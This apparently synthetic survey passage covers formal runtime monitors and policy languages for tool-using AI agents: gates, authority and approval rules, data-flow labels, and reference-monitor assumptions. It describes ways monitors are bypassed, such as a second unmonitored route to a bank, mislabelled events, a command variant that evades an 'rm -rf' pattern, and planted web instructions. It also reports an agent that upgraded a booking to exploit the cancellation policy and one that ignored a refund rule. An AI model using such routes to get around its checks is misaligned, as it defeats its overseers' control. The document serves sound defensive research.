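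Schneider noted that his monitors can't enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, even though such a limit is a safety property. They can enforce a limit counted in execution steps, because stopping the program stops the steps but not the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds a general theory on this observation. It divides events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a clock tick.

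Suppose a rule requires the assistant to confirm each payment within ten minutes. The assistant pays Ana at 14:00, and the clock ticks once a minute. After ten ticks without a confirmation, the trace still complies. The next tick breaks the rule, and no monitor can prevent a tick. The monitor could have refused the payment, but that would also have blocked every run in which the assistant would have confirmed on time. If the limit were ten further actions instead of ten minutes, the monitor could allow ten actions and then refuse everything except the confirmation.

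A monitor can enforce some rules about time. Basin and colleagues compare a rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failed attempt with one that requires delivery within three time units of a request. Both are safety properties, but only the login rule is enforceable. The monitor can't prevent the failed attempt or make time pass faster, but it can refuse any login that would break the rule.

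Requirement 2 works the same way. The monitor can only observe the user's revocation, but it can refuse the message that would break the rule. The monitor can also enforce the daily cap, because midnight only starts a new allowance and can't push anyone over the limit.

Basin and colleagues make this exact. A monitor that can halt the system can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold. First, the empty trace complies. Second, every trace that breaks the policy has a point where no continuation can make it compliant and where the latest event was one the monitor could have prevented. Third, a program can decide whether any given finite trace can still be continued into a compliant one. The third condition assumes that a program can also recognise which finite traces are possible.

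They also show how a sensible rule about errors can fail the test. The rule is that after a failure, a system must undo its steps in reverse order before it does anything else. Suppose it takes two steps, fails, undoes the second step and then fails again before undoing the first. The second failure breaks the rule. A monitor that could prevent failures could stop the system just before the second one, but monitors normally can't prevent failures, so they can't enforce the rule. A developer who wants an agent to roll back after errors would need a rule that allows for errors during the rollback.

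A program can sometimes determine whether a policy is enforceable. For policies written as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states, Basin and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as in Franco and Gershenson's result for bounded agents. If such a policy is enforceable, a program can also construct the monitor from it. For policies written in a temporal logic with explicit time limits, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the policy. If the automaton also has a stack of unlimited height, the problem is undecidable.

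### A theorem for tool-using agents

Ray adapts these classical results to language-model agents in a July 2026 preprint, and acknowledges that they supply much of the mathematics. The setting differs in that actions carry unlimited data, an executed action may be irreversible, and the monitor refuses single actions without ending the run.

Ray calls the monitor a *gate*. For each proposed action, the gate receives the history of actions that have taken effect, the proposal, and answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no predicates. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. A blocked action has no external effect and leaves the history unchanged. The gate is sound if, whatever the agent proposes, the actions that have taken effect always leave compliance possible. It is transparent if it allows every action in a compliant sequence without change or delay.

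The gate keeps its state in a *register automaton*, which has a finite set of control states, a fixed number of registers for data such as a user's name, and counters. There can be a separate counter for each recipient or other key, so the automaton can handle recipients it has never seen before. Ray's Theorem 1 states that such a gate can enforce a policy that at least one trace satisfies if and only if:

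- the policy is a safety property, and
- a register automaton of the same type, with the same predicates, can recognise which finite traces can still be continued into compliant ones.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks an action exactly when that action would move the automaton into a bad state. The gate therefore stops every violation and never blocks a compliant sequence.

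For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace breaks the policy even though each of its finite prefixes could be continued into a compliant trace. With requirement 5, for example, the assistant could make one payment and then read the calendar forever. At each step, the actions so far are also the beginning of a compliant trace, in which the assistant sends the confirmation later. Transparency requires the gate to allow the latest action in the compliant trace, and the gate can't yet distinguish the two traces, so it must allow the action here too. By induction, it allows the entire infinite trace and therefore fails to enforce the policy.

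Ray's written proof has a slip at this last step. Ray claims a contradiction with soundness, but soundness as defined only forbids reaching a point from which compliance is impossible, and this trace never reaches one. Under that definition, even a gate that permits everything would count as enforcing requirement 5. The theorem holds if soundness also requires every infinite trace the gate lets through to satisfy the policy, which Ray already assumes when discussing payments and confirmations.

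The rest of the proof turns the gate into the automaton that the theorem requires. The automaton runs the gate on any finite trace and rejects the trace as soon as the gate would alter it. Transparency ensures that the automaton accepts every trace that can still comply, and soundness ensures that it rejects all others.

Edit automata can enforce every rule that gates can, and some that gates can't. One example is requirement 5, in the version where one confirmation can cover several payments. An edit automaton enforces it by holding payments back until a confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide on each payment when the assistant proposes it. Blocking the payment interferes with runs in which a confirmation would have followed, and a payment the gate allows can't be retracted if no confirmation comes. Edit automata have this advantage only where the monitor can delay actions and release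 them later.

Neither substituting one action for another nor making random choices enlarges the set of policies that a gate can enforce. Substitution may still make a gate more useful, for example by replacing a forbidden transfer with a smaller one. Ray treats referral to a person as substitution only if the person always returns an acceptable action, and proves nothing about people who make mistakes.

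The theorem also assumes that every predicate gets a correct answer. This is a modest assumption for requirements 1 and 2, whose predicates depend on recorded amounts, recipients, dates and a revocation flag. Requirement 4 depends on whether an email contains personal data, which in Ray's account only a fallible judge can assess, and the theorem doesn't cover how often such a judge errs. The model also leaves out how blocking affects the agent's later proposals. The guarantee against violations still holds, because it applies to any sequence of proposals, but the theorem can't be used to predict how much useful work the agent will still get done.

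### Checking the rules before using them

Theorem 1 makes enforcement straightforward once someone has supplied an automaton for the policy. Predicting what a set of rules will do is harder. Ray considers a basic question, whether a rule can ever block anything. A rule that can't is probably a mistake, and a developer would like a tool that reports it. For example, a rule that blocks only single transfers that are both above 1,000 and below 500 will never block one.

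When a rule's automaton has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no tool can decide in every case whether the monitor will ever need to block anything. The proof uses *two-counter machines*, which are programs that can only add one to a counter, subtract one from it, check whether it is zero, and stop. The halting problem is undecidable even for these simple machines. Ray builds a policy whose automaton carries out one of the machine's instructions for each action the agent takes and treats the machine's stopping point as a violation. The policy then forbids something if and only if the machine eventually stops. Enforcing this policy is still easy, since the monitor only has to carry out one more instruction per action.

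Ray therefore identifies a restricted language of rules for which the question is decidable. In this language, counters can only increase, each test compares a single counter with a fixed number, and each recipient's counter is independent of the others. The restriction on comparisons is necessary because if a test could compare two rising counters, one could record additions and the other subtractions, and their difference would act as a counter that goes up and down. The restricted language still covers the daily cap, the ban on sending after revocation, limits on the number of actions per day, and the requirement that a user log in before gaining access.

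The decision procedure relies on two simplifications. With a cap of 1,000, all totals above 1,000 have the same consequences, so the procedure can treat them all as 1,001. Because recipients are independent, if any run can take somebody over the cap, a run with only one recipient can too. The procedure therefore only has to track one recipient and a finite number of totals, however many people the assistant might pay. Ray proves that the problem is in PSPACE, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules. A program accompanying the preprint compares the simplified and full versions of the automaton on small cases, with caps of up to three and traces of up to five actions. Ray describes this as a regression check, not a mechanised proof.

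The exact wording of a rule can determine whether it belongs to this language. The daily cap does, because each day gets a new counter and no total ever has to go down. A trusted clock must supply the date, since an agent that could choose it could give itself a new allowance. But a cap per calendar day lets the assistant send Ana 1,000 just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this, but the monitor would have to subtract each transfer once it was a day old. A rule that restored part of the allowance after a refund would also need subtraction. Both rules fall outside the restricted language, but this alone does not make them undecidable, and a monitor could enforce either with a short list of recent transfers.

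## Writing authority, constraints and operating limits as formal rules

A monitor can enforce a daily cap only after someone has translated the English sentence into a counter and a comparison. Three kinds of requirement usually translate well into formal rules. *Authority* rules specify who may do what, for whom and until when. *Constraints* specify what must have happened before an action. *Operating limits* specify how much the system may do, and how often, when, where and to whom.

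### Authority

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes an agent's capability, role and authority. *Capability* is what the agent can technically do with its model, tools and credentials. Its *role* is the job it has been told to do. *Authority* is what a user or organisation has permitted. A language model told to work as a research analyst may still be able to compose a valid order and send it to a broker, because the instruction steers the model but sets no enforceable boundary. Access to a tool that places orders does not mean that the user or organisation has permitted the model to place them.

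For the assistant, authority can take the form of recorded grants. Each grant names an agent, a user, a limit and an expiry time, and the rule for transfers is:

∀ *x* : Transfer. ∃ *g* : Grant. *g* ≺ *x* ∧ *g*.agent = *x*.agent ∧ *g*.user = *x*.user ∧ *x*.amount ≤ *g*.limit ∧ *x*.time < *g*.expiry ∧ ¬∃ *r* : Revoke. (*g* ≺ *r* ≺ *x* ∧ *r*.grant = *g*.id)

Every transfer needs an earlier grant from this user to this agent that covers the amount, has not expired and has not since been revoked. The revocation condition is requirement 2 applied to transfers. Because a transfer without a grant breaks the rule, the formula forbids transfers by default. Shajari adopts the same default and denies any consequential action that the authority record leaves unspecified.

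That record has eleven components, among them the permitted actions, the resources those actions may touch, value limits, delegation rights, approval requirements, permitted environments and a period of validity. The user declares a *ceiling*, and the agent's *effective authority* at any moment may be lower. In one example, the evidence that a trading agent is reliable comes from tests in calm markets. When volatility rises beyond the tested range, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply. The system may then cut the agent's limits or require human approval, even though the agent hasn't changed.

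Keeping effective authority under the ceiling requires a way to compare two authorities. Shajari writes *A* ⪯ *B* when *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any component, which means that *B* allows every request *A* allows. Some pairs cannot be ranked. For example, permission to send 500 to anyone and permission to send 1,000 to Ana alone each allow something the other forbids.

Authority can also shrink between a decision and its effect. Suppose a system approves and queues an order under version 41 of an agent's authority, and a cut to the agent's limit then creates version 42. A program at the point of execution compares the two version numbers and rejects the order, which must go through authorisation again. Shajari tested this in a prototype with a simulated broker. The paper claims only that the tests show the mechanism works in that program, in one domain.

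### Delegation

An agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent. If *g* is the delegator and *h* the sub-agent, the natural rule is that at every time *t*:

{*q* : *h* may do *q* at *t*} ⊆ {*q* : *g* may do *q* at *t*}

The easiest way to guarantee that a sub-agent never has more authority than its delegator is to compute its authority as the intersection of what it was granted and what the delegator currently holds. The subset condition then holds by construction and, by induction, down a chain of any length. It also still holds after the user reduces the delegator's authority, whereas a copy of the delegator's permissions made at the start would be out of date.

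The subset condition is too weak for budgets because it compares single requests, while a budget limits their total. Suppose the assistant may send each recipient 1,000 a day and starts two sub-agents, each with the same limit. Neither sub-agent has more authority than the assistant, but together they can send Ana 2,000 a day. To prevent this, either all three agents must share one counter, or the assistant must divide its allowance so that the parts add up to no more than 1,000. Shajari leaves to future work the wider problem of individually authorised actions by several agents combining into something harmful.

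### Requirement 3: approval before large transfers

"No transfer above 500 goes out without prior human approval" looks like a one-line formula:

∀ *x* : Transfer. *x*.amount > 500 → ∃ *a* : Approve. *a* ≺ *x*

This is well formed and nearly useless. Once the user has approved anything at all, every later transfer satisfies it. The approval has to match the transfer, and it has to be used up:

∀ *x* : Transfer. *x*.amount > 500 → ∃ *a* : Approve. *a* ≺ *x* ∧ *a*.id = *x*.approval ∧ *a*.approver ∈ Approvers ∧ *a*.recipient = *x*.recipient ∧ *a*.amount = *x*.amount ∧ *x*.time − *a*.time ≤ 1 hour ∧ ¬∃ *y* : Transfer. (*y* ≺ *x* ∧ *y*.approval = *a*.id)

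If the user approves sending 600 to Ana, the assistant can no longer send the 600 to Ben, raise it to 900, send it next week or send it twice. None of these conditions is in the English sentence, although most people who wrote it would want them all. Somebody also has to choose the one-hour limit.

The rule is a safety property because a trace violates it at the moment of the transfer. A monitor can't produce an approval, but it can refuse a transfer that lacks one, and it only has to store unused approvals. Shajari describes a compact way to match approvals to transfers, in which the authorising service computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the action, its target, its parameters and the environment. The enforcement point recomputes the hash from what the agent submits and rejects the action if the two hashes differ. The prototype does not include this mechanism.

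The longer formula still allows the assistant to send 450 twice, because the original sentence covers only single transfers. If the user meant a total, the error is in that sentence. The formula also relies on the approval record, but it cannot establish that a person wrote the record or that the person read the request first.

### Order and preconditions

Most of the constraints that He and colleagues wrote for their airline, retail and office-work benchmarks have a single pattern: before this action, that check. The simplest requires a cancellation to follow a lookup of the same reservation:

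∀ *c* : Cancel. ∃ *l* : Lookup. *l* ≺ *c* ∧ *l*.id = *c*.id

If the agent looks up reservation 456 and then tries to cancel 123, the monitor finds no matching lookup and blocks the cancellation. It also reports which rule failed, so the agent can look up 123 and try again. Other monitors, such as Agent-C, also support ordering rules.

The formula sets no time limit on "earlier", so a lookup from the start of a long conversation still counts, even if the agent has changed the reservation since. Requiring that no update to the same reservation come between *l* and *c* would fix this for the agent's own changes, but not for changes that other people make directly in the airline's database.

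Some constraints concern where a value came from. The agent should not invent the amount of a refund, so He et al. use a *value-flow* predicate, which holds when the amount passed to the refund tool depends on the result of a reservation lookup. Their verifier records which tools' results went into each variable in the agent's plan. This rules out made-up amounts but still allows wrong ones, such as twice the ticket price, which also depends on the lookup.

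The tool contracts described earlier each cover one call at a time. To check a plan against them, the checker carries forward a formula Σ that describes everything it knows at a given step, and adds what each contract guarantees about a tool's result as the plan passes that tool. When a branch with condition *g* leads to a call whose inputs must satisfy *P*, the checker must prove:

Σ ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*

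Suppose a payment tool requires a positive amount, and the plan pays *price* − *discount*. If Σ includes only the assumption that neither number is negative, the implication fails, since the two could be equal, and the checker rejects the plan. If the planner puts the payment on a branch with the condition *price* > *discount*, the implication holds. The checker also proves that the branches at each step cover every case. A plan that cancels bookings less than 24 hours old and refuses those more than 24 hours old would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old.

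Rules that look forward need different treatment. One of the office-work rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it:

∀ *w* : Write. ∃ *r* : Read. *w* ≺ *r* ∧ *r*.path = *w*.path

This is a liveness property, like the rule about confirmations. He and colleagues therefore have the plan verifier check that every path through the plan contains the read, and have the monitor check for missing reads when the task ends.

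The system's task completion rate is more informative than its record of zero violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0 per cent of airline tasks and 90.4 per cent of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0 and 46.5 per cent for the best alternative. With GPT-5.4-mini, it completed 60 per cent of airline tasks and the best alternative completed 50 per cent, but that lead may not be real. Over five further runs with a smaller planning budget, the system averaged 50.8 per cent and the best alternative 48.0, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the office-work tasks, no model exceeded 18.6 per cent.

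Much of the retail gain probably came from the plans rather than the formulas. Without a plan, Opus made the required change in only 57 per cent of the retail tasks that needed one, and it often gathered all the facts and then passed the customer to a human. A verified plan specified when to act. Planning also raises the cost, because the system writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The average airline task cost about 80 cents with Opus, compared with 32 cents for the agent alone.

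### Operating limits

Limits are the easiest of the three kinds to write, since their predicates are mostly comparisons of numbers and membership of lists. Here are five for the assistant:

| Limit | Rule for each action *x* | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | the sum of transfers to *x*.recipient on *x*.day, including *x*, is at most 1,000 | one total per recipient and day |
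| Rate | the number of emails sent in the hour up to *x*.time, including *x*, is at most 20 | the times of the last 20 emails |
| Time | 9:00 ≤ *x*.time < 17:00 | nothing |
| Place | *x*.environment ∈ {test server, office server} | nothing |
| Destination | *x*.recipient ∈ Approved | nothing |

The last row covers the easy part of requirement 4. The rest depends on whether an email contains personal data, which is harder to determine. A later section covers predicates of that kind.

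The budget rule needs a language with a sum or a counter. The quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" can express that an earlier call existed, but they can't add up amounts over an unlimited number of calls.

He and colleagues include similar limits among their 98 rules. An airline booking may use at most three gift cards, and an agent that manages servers may run between 0 and 500 copies of a program. These limits are hard to get wrong because the number is a field in the tool call. Other rules test text that is only an imperfect sign of what the rule is meant to protect. One forbids deleting resources in any server group whose name contains "prod", short for production. It would protect a group called "product-demo" but not a live system called "main".

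The rules for typed commands are weaker still. On Unix systems `rm` deletes files, and one rule refuses any command that contains `rm -rf` or one of three close variants. The command `rm -r -f reports` does the same thing as `rm -rf reports`, but it passes. Another rule, meant to stop the agent from deleting spreadsheets and documents, refuses any command that contains both "rm" and an extension such as ".csv". As printed, it also refuses `python transform.py sales.csv`, because "transform" contains "rm". Both rules are exact formulas that a monitor can enforce perfectly, but enforcing them still allows a violation and blocks a harmless action.

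### Rules about effects instead of commands

A script can delete or upload a file without any telltale word in the command that starts it, so better text patterns would not solve this. In *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), the rules govern what a command does. The monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds outgoing network traffic, and records the command's requests to the operating system. It then translates the record into a sequence drawn from eleven *abstract actions*, such as read, copy and upload. If the rules permit the whole sequence, the monitor keeps the file changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

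The rules use labels on a scale such as Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Each file has a label, and so does the agent's working memory. *T* is the memory's label, and *a* ⊔ *b* is the higher of labels *a* and *b*. When the agent reads a file labelled *ℓ*, *T* becomes *T* ⊔ *ℓ*. When it writes to a file from memory, the file's label rises to at least *T*. When it copies one file to another without reading it, the source's label goes with the data and *T* does not change.

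In the researchers' example, a company's server inventory is Sensitive and a status report is Public. A rule allows uploads of Public files only. The agent uploads the report, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies the inventory over the report and runs the same upload command. The monitor blocks it, because the report is now Sensitive. No rule about the text of the command could distinguish the two uploads, since the text is identical. Passing the data through several temporary files doesn't get around the rule, because the label follows each copy.

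The method is deliberately conservative. If a script reads one file and later writes another, the monitor treats data as having passed from the first to the second. *T* also never falls, so an agent that has read one sensitive file counts as holding sensitive data for the rest of the run. Security systems of this type often include an operation for lowering a label, but Sistla and colleagues left this out because their policy did not need it.

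They tested a single policy on two sets of coding tasks, with 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones. On runs within the system's scope, it stopped every attack and wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless runs in one set and 5.0 per cent in the other. The scope excludes attacks that go through databases or background programs the monitor does not trace, though the monitor can refuse contact with these. It also excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as code with deliberate, subtle errors.

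### Proving that a policy has a property

Tether's benchmark policy combines several smaller policies, with about two dozen rules in total. With that many rules, reading them one by one is a poor way to find out what they allow together. Since the rules are formulas, a program can check them against another formula that expresses their purpose.

Take a rule for network connections, written by someone who wants to allow two ports on approved hosts:

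allow if host ∈ Approved ∧ port = 443 ∨ port = 8443

The intended property is that every allowed connection goes to an approved host. To test it, we ask a solver for values that satisfy the rule and break the property:

host ∉ Approved ∧ ((host ∈ Approved ∧ port = 443) ∨ port = 8443)

The inner brackets show how a computer reads the rule, because "and" binds more tightly than "or". The first alternative contradicts host ∉ Approved, which leaves port = 8443. The solver can therefore return a stranger's host with port 8443 as a *counterexample*, a concrete connection that the rule allows and its author would not. The repair is to put brackets around the two ports:

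allow if host ∈ Approved ∧ (port = 443 ∨ port = 8443)

The query now requires the host to be both approved and not approved. No values satisfy it, which proves the property for every host and port without trying any of them.

This is enough for a rule that checks one request at a time. When a policy depends on earlier events, the counterexample may be a sequence of actions. Suppose the only rule is the one above about uploading files, and everything else is allowed. The property to check is that no data above Public leaves for the network. The agent reads the inventory, which raises *T* to Sensitive, and then types the contents into a web request. The rule doesn't apply, because the request sends data from the agent's memory rather than uploading a file. Sistla and colleagues present the upload rule as a simplification, and their full policy also has rules for direct sends.

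To show that no such sequence exists, someone has to prove a statement about traces of every length. The researchers write their policies in Lean, a language in which a small program checks each step of a proof, and the person who writes the policy can state which situations must never arise. One of their examples is that the agent's memory must never hold Secret data, that is, *T* ≤ Sensitive at all times. Their policy allows a file read or a network download into memory only if the source is labelled Sensitive or lower. The property then follows by induction:

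1. At the start *T* is at the lowest label, so the condition holds.
2. Suppose it holds before some action. If the action is an allowed read or download from a source labelled *ℓ*, then *T* becomes *T* ⊔ *ℓ*. Both labels are at most Sensitive, so the higher of the two is as well.
3. No other action changes *T*, and a refused action changes nothing.

The condition therefore holds after any sequence of actions the agent tries. If the rule about downloads were missing, the second step would fail, with a download from a source labelled Secret as a one-step counterexample.

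Sistla and colleagues also prove four facts about the policy language that hold for every policy written in it. Adding a permissive rule never cancels a refusal by another rule in the same policy. A policy declared to *require* another can't allow anything the required policy denies. The order of the rules makes no difference. A refused action leaves all labels and privileges unchanged. With these guarantees, a security team can write a required policy and let other teams add their own rules, without checking each addition for loopholes in the required policy.

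All these proofs concern abstract actions. If the tracing program overlooks some way of copying a file, the copy keeps a label that is too low, and data can leak while every theorem remains true. To find such cases, the researchers generate random sequences of file operations, carry out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compare the monitor's decision with the correct one.

### From a sentence to a formula

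A proof about a policy takes the formula that states the property as given. Someone has to translate that formula, and the policy's rules, from ordinary language. Language models can do this quickly, but according to Dantas and colleagues, their output usually follows the grammar of the formal language and often doesn't mean what the original sentence meant. PDDL, for example, is a language that describes a planning problem by its objects, starting situation and goal. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL were semantically correct.

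A formal goal can be valid and still omit part of the instruction it translates. For example, the instruction is "put the red block on the blue one and leave the green one on the table", and a translator writes the goal as on(red, blue), omitting the green block. The file is valid and a planner solves it, but the plan may put the green block anywhere.

The percentages come from one benchmark, which tests describing problems in a planning language, a different task from writing rules about an agent's conduct. They also cover only the models tested, and newer models may well do better. Dantas and colleagues, whose review reports the percentages, searched six databases in ten days in May 2026 without registering their protocol in advance. They found 71 distinct records, which one reviewer reduced to 38 studies. Three authors later screened a repeated search independently and agreed well (Fleiss'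 κ = 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review rates 6 of the studies at low risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and 12 at high risk, and the other 6 made no empirical claim to rate. It also grades the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine for how far a body of evidence can be trusted. Seven of the claims, each based on one or two studies in a narrow domain, receive the lowest grade, "very low", which means that further studies would probably give substantially different figures.

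So the exact rate is uncertain, but even a much better rate would leave a problem because a policy consists of many rules. If each formula is right with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, the probability that all 24 airline rules are right is 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29.

Human checking doesn't remove every error either. In the airline policy of He and colleagues, a customer may receive a certificate worth 100 per passenger if a flight was cancelled and 50 per passenger if it was delayed. The central part of the printed formula is:

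*c*.amount = 100 · passengers ∨ *c*.amount = 50 · passengers

A separate formula requires an earlier status check that returned "cancelled" or "delayed". Nothing connects the two. Suppose a flight with two passengers on the booking is delayed and the agent issues a certificate for 200. The policy allows 100, but the trace satisfies both formulas. A correct version has to tie the amount to the status:

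(status = cancelled ∧ *c*.amount = 100 · passengers) ∨ (status = delayed ∧ *c*.amount = 50 · passengers)

The rule must also require the flight status and the number of passengers to come from the same reservation. Otherwise, the agent could combine one customer's cancelled flight with a larger passenger count from another reservation. The paper abbreviates its formulas, so the code may be stricter.

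A wrong formula of this kind is more dangerous than a missing one. If the compensation clause had no formula, someone checking the policy clause by clause would notice the gap. Here the clause has a formula, and the airline pays double even though the plan verifier correctly proves that every plan satisfies it, the monitor correctly enforces it on every call, and the final report correctly lists no violations.

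### What counterexamples and reviewers can catch

A solver can find some errors without information about what the author meant, by checking whether a rule ever blocks anything that the other rules would allow. In the retail benchmark, the customer's payment method must come from the user's profile or from the order. The printed formula accepts a payment method if it appears in the profile, or if the agent has looked up the order. The second condition does not check the payment method, and another rule already requires the agent to look up the order before making any change. The payment rule therefore blocks nothing more, and a solver would report it as redundant. A person would then have to decide whether the author intended the redundancy.

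The compensation formula would pass that test, because it blocks a certificate for 170. To expose its error, someone has to supply a second statement to compare it with, such as "a delay never earns more than 50 per passenger". The solver then returns a counterexample: the delayed flight, the two passengers and the certificate for 200. An airline manager who can't read the formula can see at once that this result is wrong.

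The second statement can also be another translation of the same clause. Two people, or two language models, formalise the clause separately, and the solver looks for a trace that one version accepts and the other rejects. Whoever owns the policy can then decide whether that trace should be allowed. Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it looks, because both translators may have misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and two copies of one language model very likely would.

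Human reviewers are best at noticing omissions from the rules. Reading traces tends to reveal omissions that reading formulas does not, because reviewers can notice an odd sequence of actions even when it breaks no rule.

In one trace that He and colleagues recorded, a customer asked an agent without a monitor to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline lets customers cancel business bookings. The run received full marks on the benchmark. The researchers call the upgrade an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit, and note that their monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had skipped the flown-status check. But an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again, ran the check and then cancelled would satisfy both of the printed cancellation formulas. A solver would flag this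 only if someone had first written a rule against it. The obvious rule, a ban on cancelling after an upgrade, would also stop a customer who upgraded in good faith and then fell ill.

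## What enforcement outside the agent depends on

A correct formula for the daily cap does nothing until something applies it to the assistant's actions. The easiest way to apply a rule is to write it in English in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's first message. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this failed. A shop's customer-service agent had a rule in its system prompt that refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, and the agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to send it there.

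A rule in a prompt affects the agent's actions only through the model's computation, which also takes in the customer's complaints and emails and web pages written by strangers. If the model proposes a forbidden refund, the rule cannot block it. Models newer than Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025, may well follow such rules more often, but that would not guarantee that they always do.

A separate program can check the refund itself, whatever led the model to propose it. Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have used the term *reference monitor* for a program of this kind that meets three demands:

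- It sees every relevant action before the action takes effect. This is called *complete mediation*.
- The agent cannot change it or switch it off.
- It is small enough for people to verify.

A program that checks the assistant's payments can fail any of these demands. It fails the first if the assistant has another way to pay. It fails the second if the assistant can run commands on the same computer with the same permissions, because it could then edit the file that contains the cap. It also fails if payments go through unchecked whenever the monitor crashes, since the assistant could cause a crash. The third demand is easy to meet for the counter and comparison behind the daily cap, but not for a monitor that is itself a large language model.

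### A guarantee that assumes nothing about the model

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves what such a monitor guarantees. Its main example is an agent that a security firm uses to test a client's website. The agent may send requests only to the client's addresses, may only read pages, may send at most 10,000 requests, and may report its findings only to the firm's dashboard. One of the pages it reads contains hidden instructions to send the findings to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the monitor blocks the request because the address is out of scope.

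The rules form a *contract* *C*. An *event* *e* records one effect, with its type (a network request, a file access or the running of a program), its parameters, the time and the agent responsible. Given the record τ of earlier events, *e* is *admissible* if five conditions hold:

1. Its target is in scope.
2. The contract allows this kind of effect.
3. The contract does not separately forbid it.
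4. For every budgeted resource *r*, cost*ᵣ*(*e*) plus the total cost*ᵣ* of the events in τ is at most the budget *B*(*r*).
5. Every disclosure that the event declares goes to a permitted destination.

The monitor starts with an empty record. It lets each admissible event through and adds it to the record, and it refuses any other event and leaves the record unchanged. If Run*_C*(*P*) is the record that results from a sequence of proposals *P*, the soundness theorem states that:

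for every finite *P*, Run*_C*(*P*) satisfies *C*

A record satisfies *C* if each event in it was admissible given the events before it. The proof that the monitor's record always satisfies *C* uses the same kind of induction as for the daily cap. The empty record satisfies *C*, and the monitor adds an event only after checking that it is admissible.

The theorem holds for any sequence of proposals, so it covers an agent that follows planted instructions and one that tries to break the rules. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. It is short and almost follows from the definitions. It uses nothing specific to the five conditions, so it would work for any test of the next event against the record. This generality is useful because the contract language is narrow. Earlier events matter only through running totals, and the list of resources is finite. The daily cap would need a separate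 resource for each recipient and day. Requirement 2 does not fit, because no running total records that the user has revoked access. The revocation could, however, trigger a switch to a stricter contract.

The theorem mainly shows which parts of the system a user has to trust. It is about the monitor's record, so drawing a conclusion about the bank account also requires what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption, which is that every real effect of the modelled kinds becomes an event and reaches the monitor before the effect happens. This assumption combines complete mediation, which includes that a refused action does not take place, with correct *event extraction*, which means that each event accurately describes the effect it stands for. Lean does not check either part. Whoever deploys the system has to establish both, and the paper has no experiments on how often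 real systems meet these conditions.

### A second route to the bank

Suppose a monitor checks every call to the assistant's payment tool, but the assistant also has a web browser logged in to the user's bank. It sends Ana 1,000 through the tool and another 1,000 through the bank's website. The monitor's record contains one transfer of 1,000 and satisfies the cap, but Ana has received 2,000. The theorem is still true of the record, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the money because one transfer bypassed the monitor.

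It is safer to give the bank password only to the monitor and keep the assistant's browser logged out. The assistant can then reach the bank's website, but only the monitor can make payments. If the developer instead put a check on each route to the bank, they might miss one.

Some agents also install new tools during a run. An operator might want to approve only tools that never attempt a forbidden effect, but David and colleagues show by the halting-problem argument that no procedure can decide this for every tool. With a monitor, the operator doesn't need to decide this, provided that the new tool runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose only way out is through the monitor. A tool that can load its own code into the operating system or contact hardware directly would bypass the monitor.

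### Events that misdescribe what happens

A monitor on the only route to the bank can still record the wrong information. Suppose that yesterday the assistant scheduled a payment of 600 to Ana for today, and the monitor counted it towards yesterday's total. Today the assistant sends her another 600. The record shows 600 on each day, but the bank pays Ana 1,200 today. The monitor recorded both amounts correctly, but it used the date of each request, and the rule depends on the date of payment.

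A monitor's location determines what it can record. A monitor in the operating system can detect that a program has connected to the bank, but encryption hides the amount and the recipient. In the website-testing example, such a monitor could not distinguish a request that reads a page from one that submits data. David and colleagues therefore place the check before encryption, for example in the program that carries out the agent's tool calls.

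Scripts cause a similar problem. If the assistant may run programs, a monitor that records tool calls might show only that it ran `monthly.py`, when the script paid Ana five times. *VIGIL*, the monitor for packaged agent skills, assumes a complete record of tool calls and can't observe what a script computes internally. A monitor can block all scripts, or it can trace their system calls, as Tether does. For payments, a simpler solution is to run the script in a sandbox without the bank password. The script then has to request each payment from the monitor, so the monitor doesn't need to analyze the script.

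It is also easy to make mistakes when turning raw tool calls into events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorted calls into types by looking for words in the tools' names. It treated "ack", as in "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but this also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Some tools that only read data were counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised the share of successful attacks that the paper's rules detected from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent. A false approval is especially dangerous in a live monitor, because the monitor would allow an action that nobody had approved.

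A verified monitor would not have caught these mistakes. In the same study, the researchers ran 483 recorded attacks through MonPoly, an established program for checking logs against temporal rules, and two other monitors. One of those two has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but all three flagged the same 347 attacks. Their results matched because they received the same events, and would also have matched if those events had been mislabeled.

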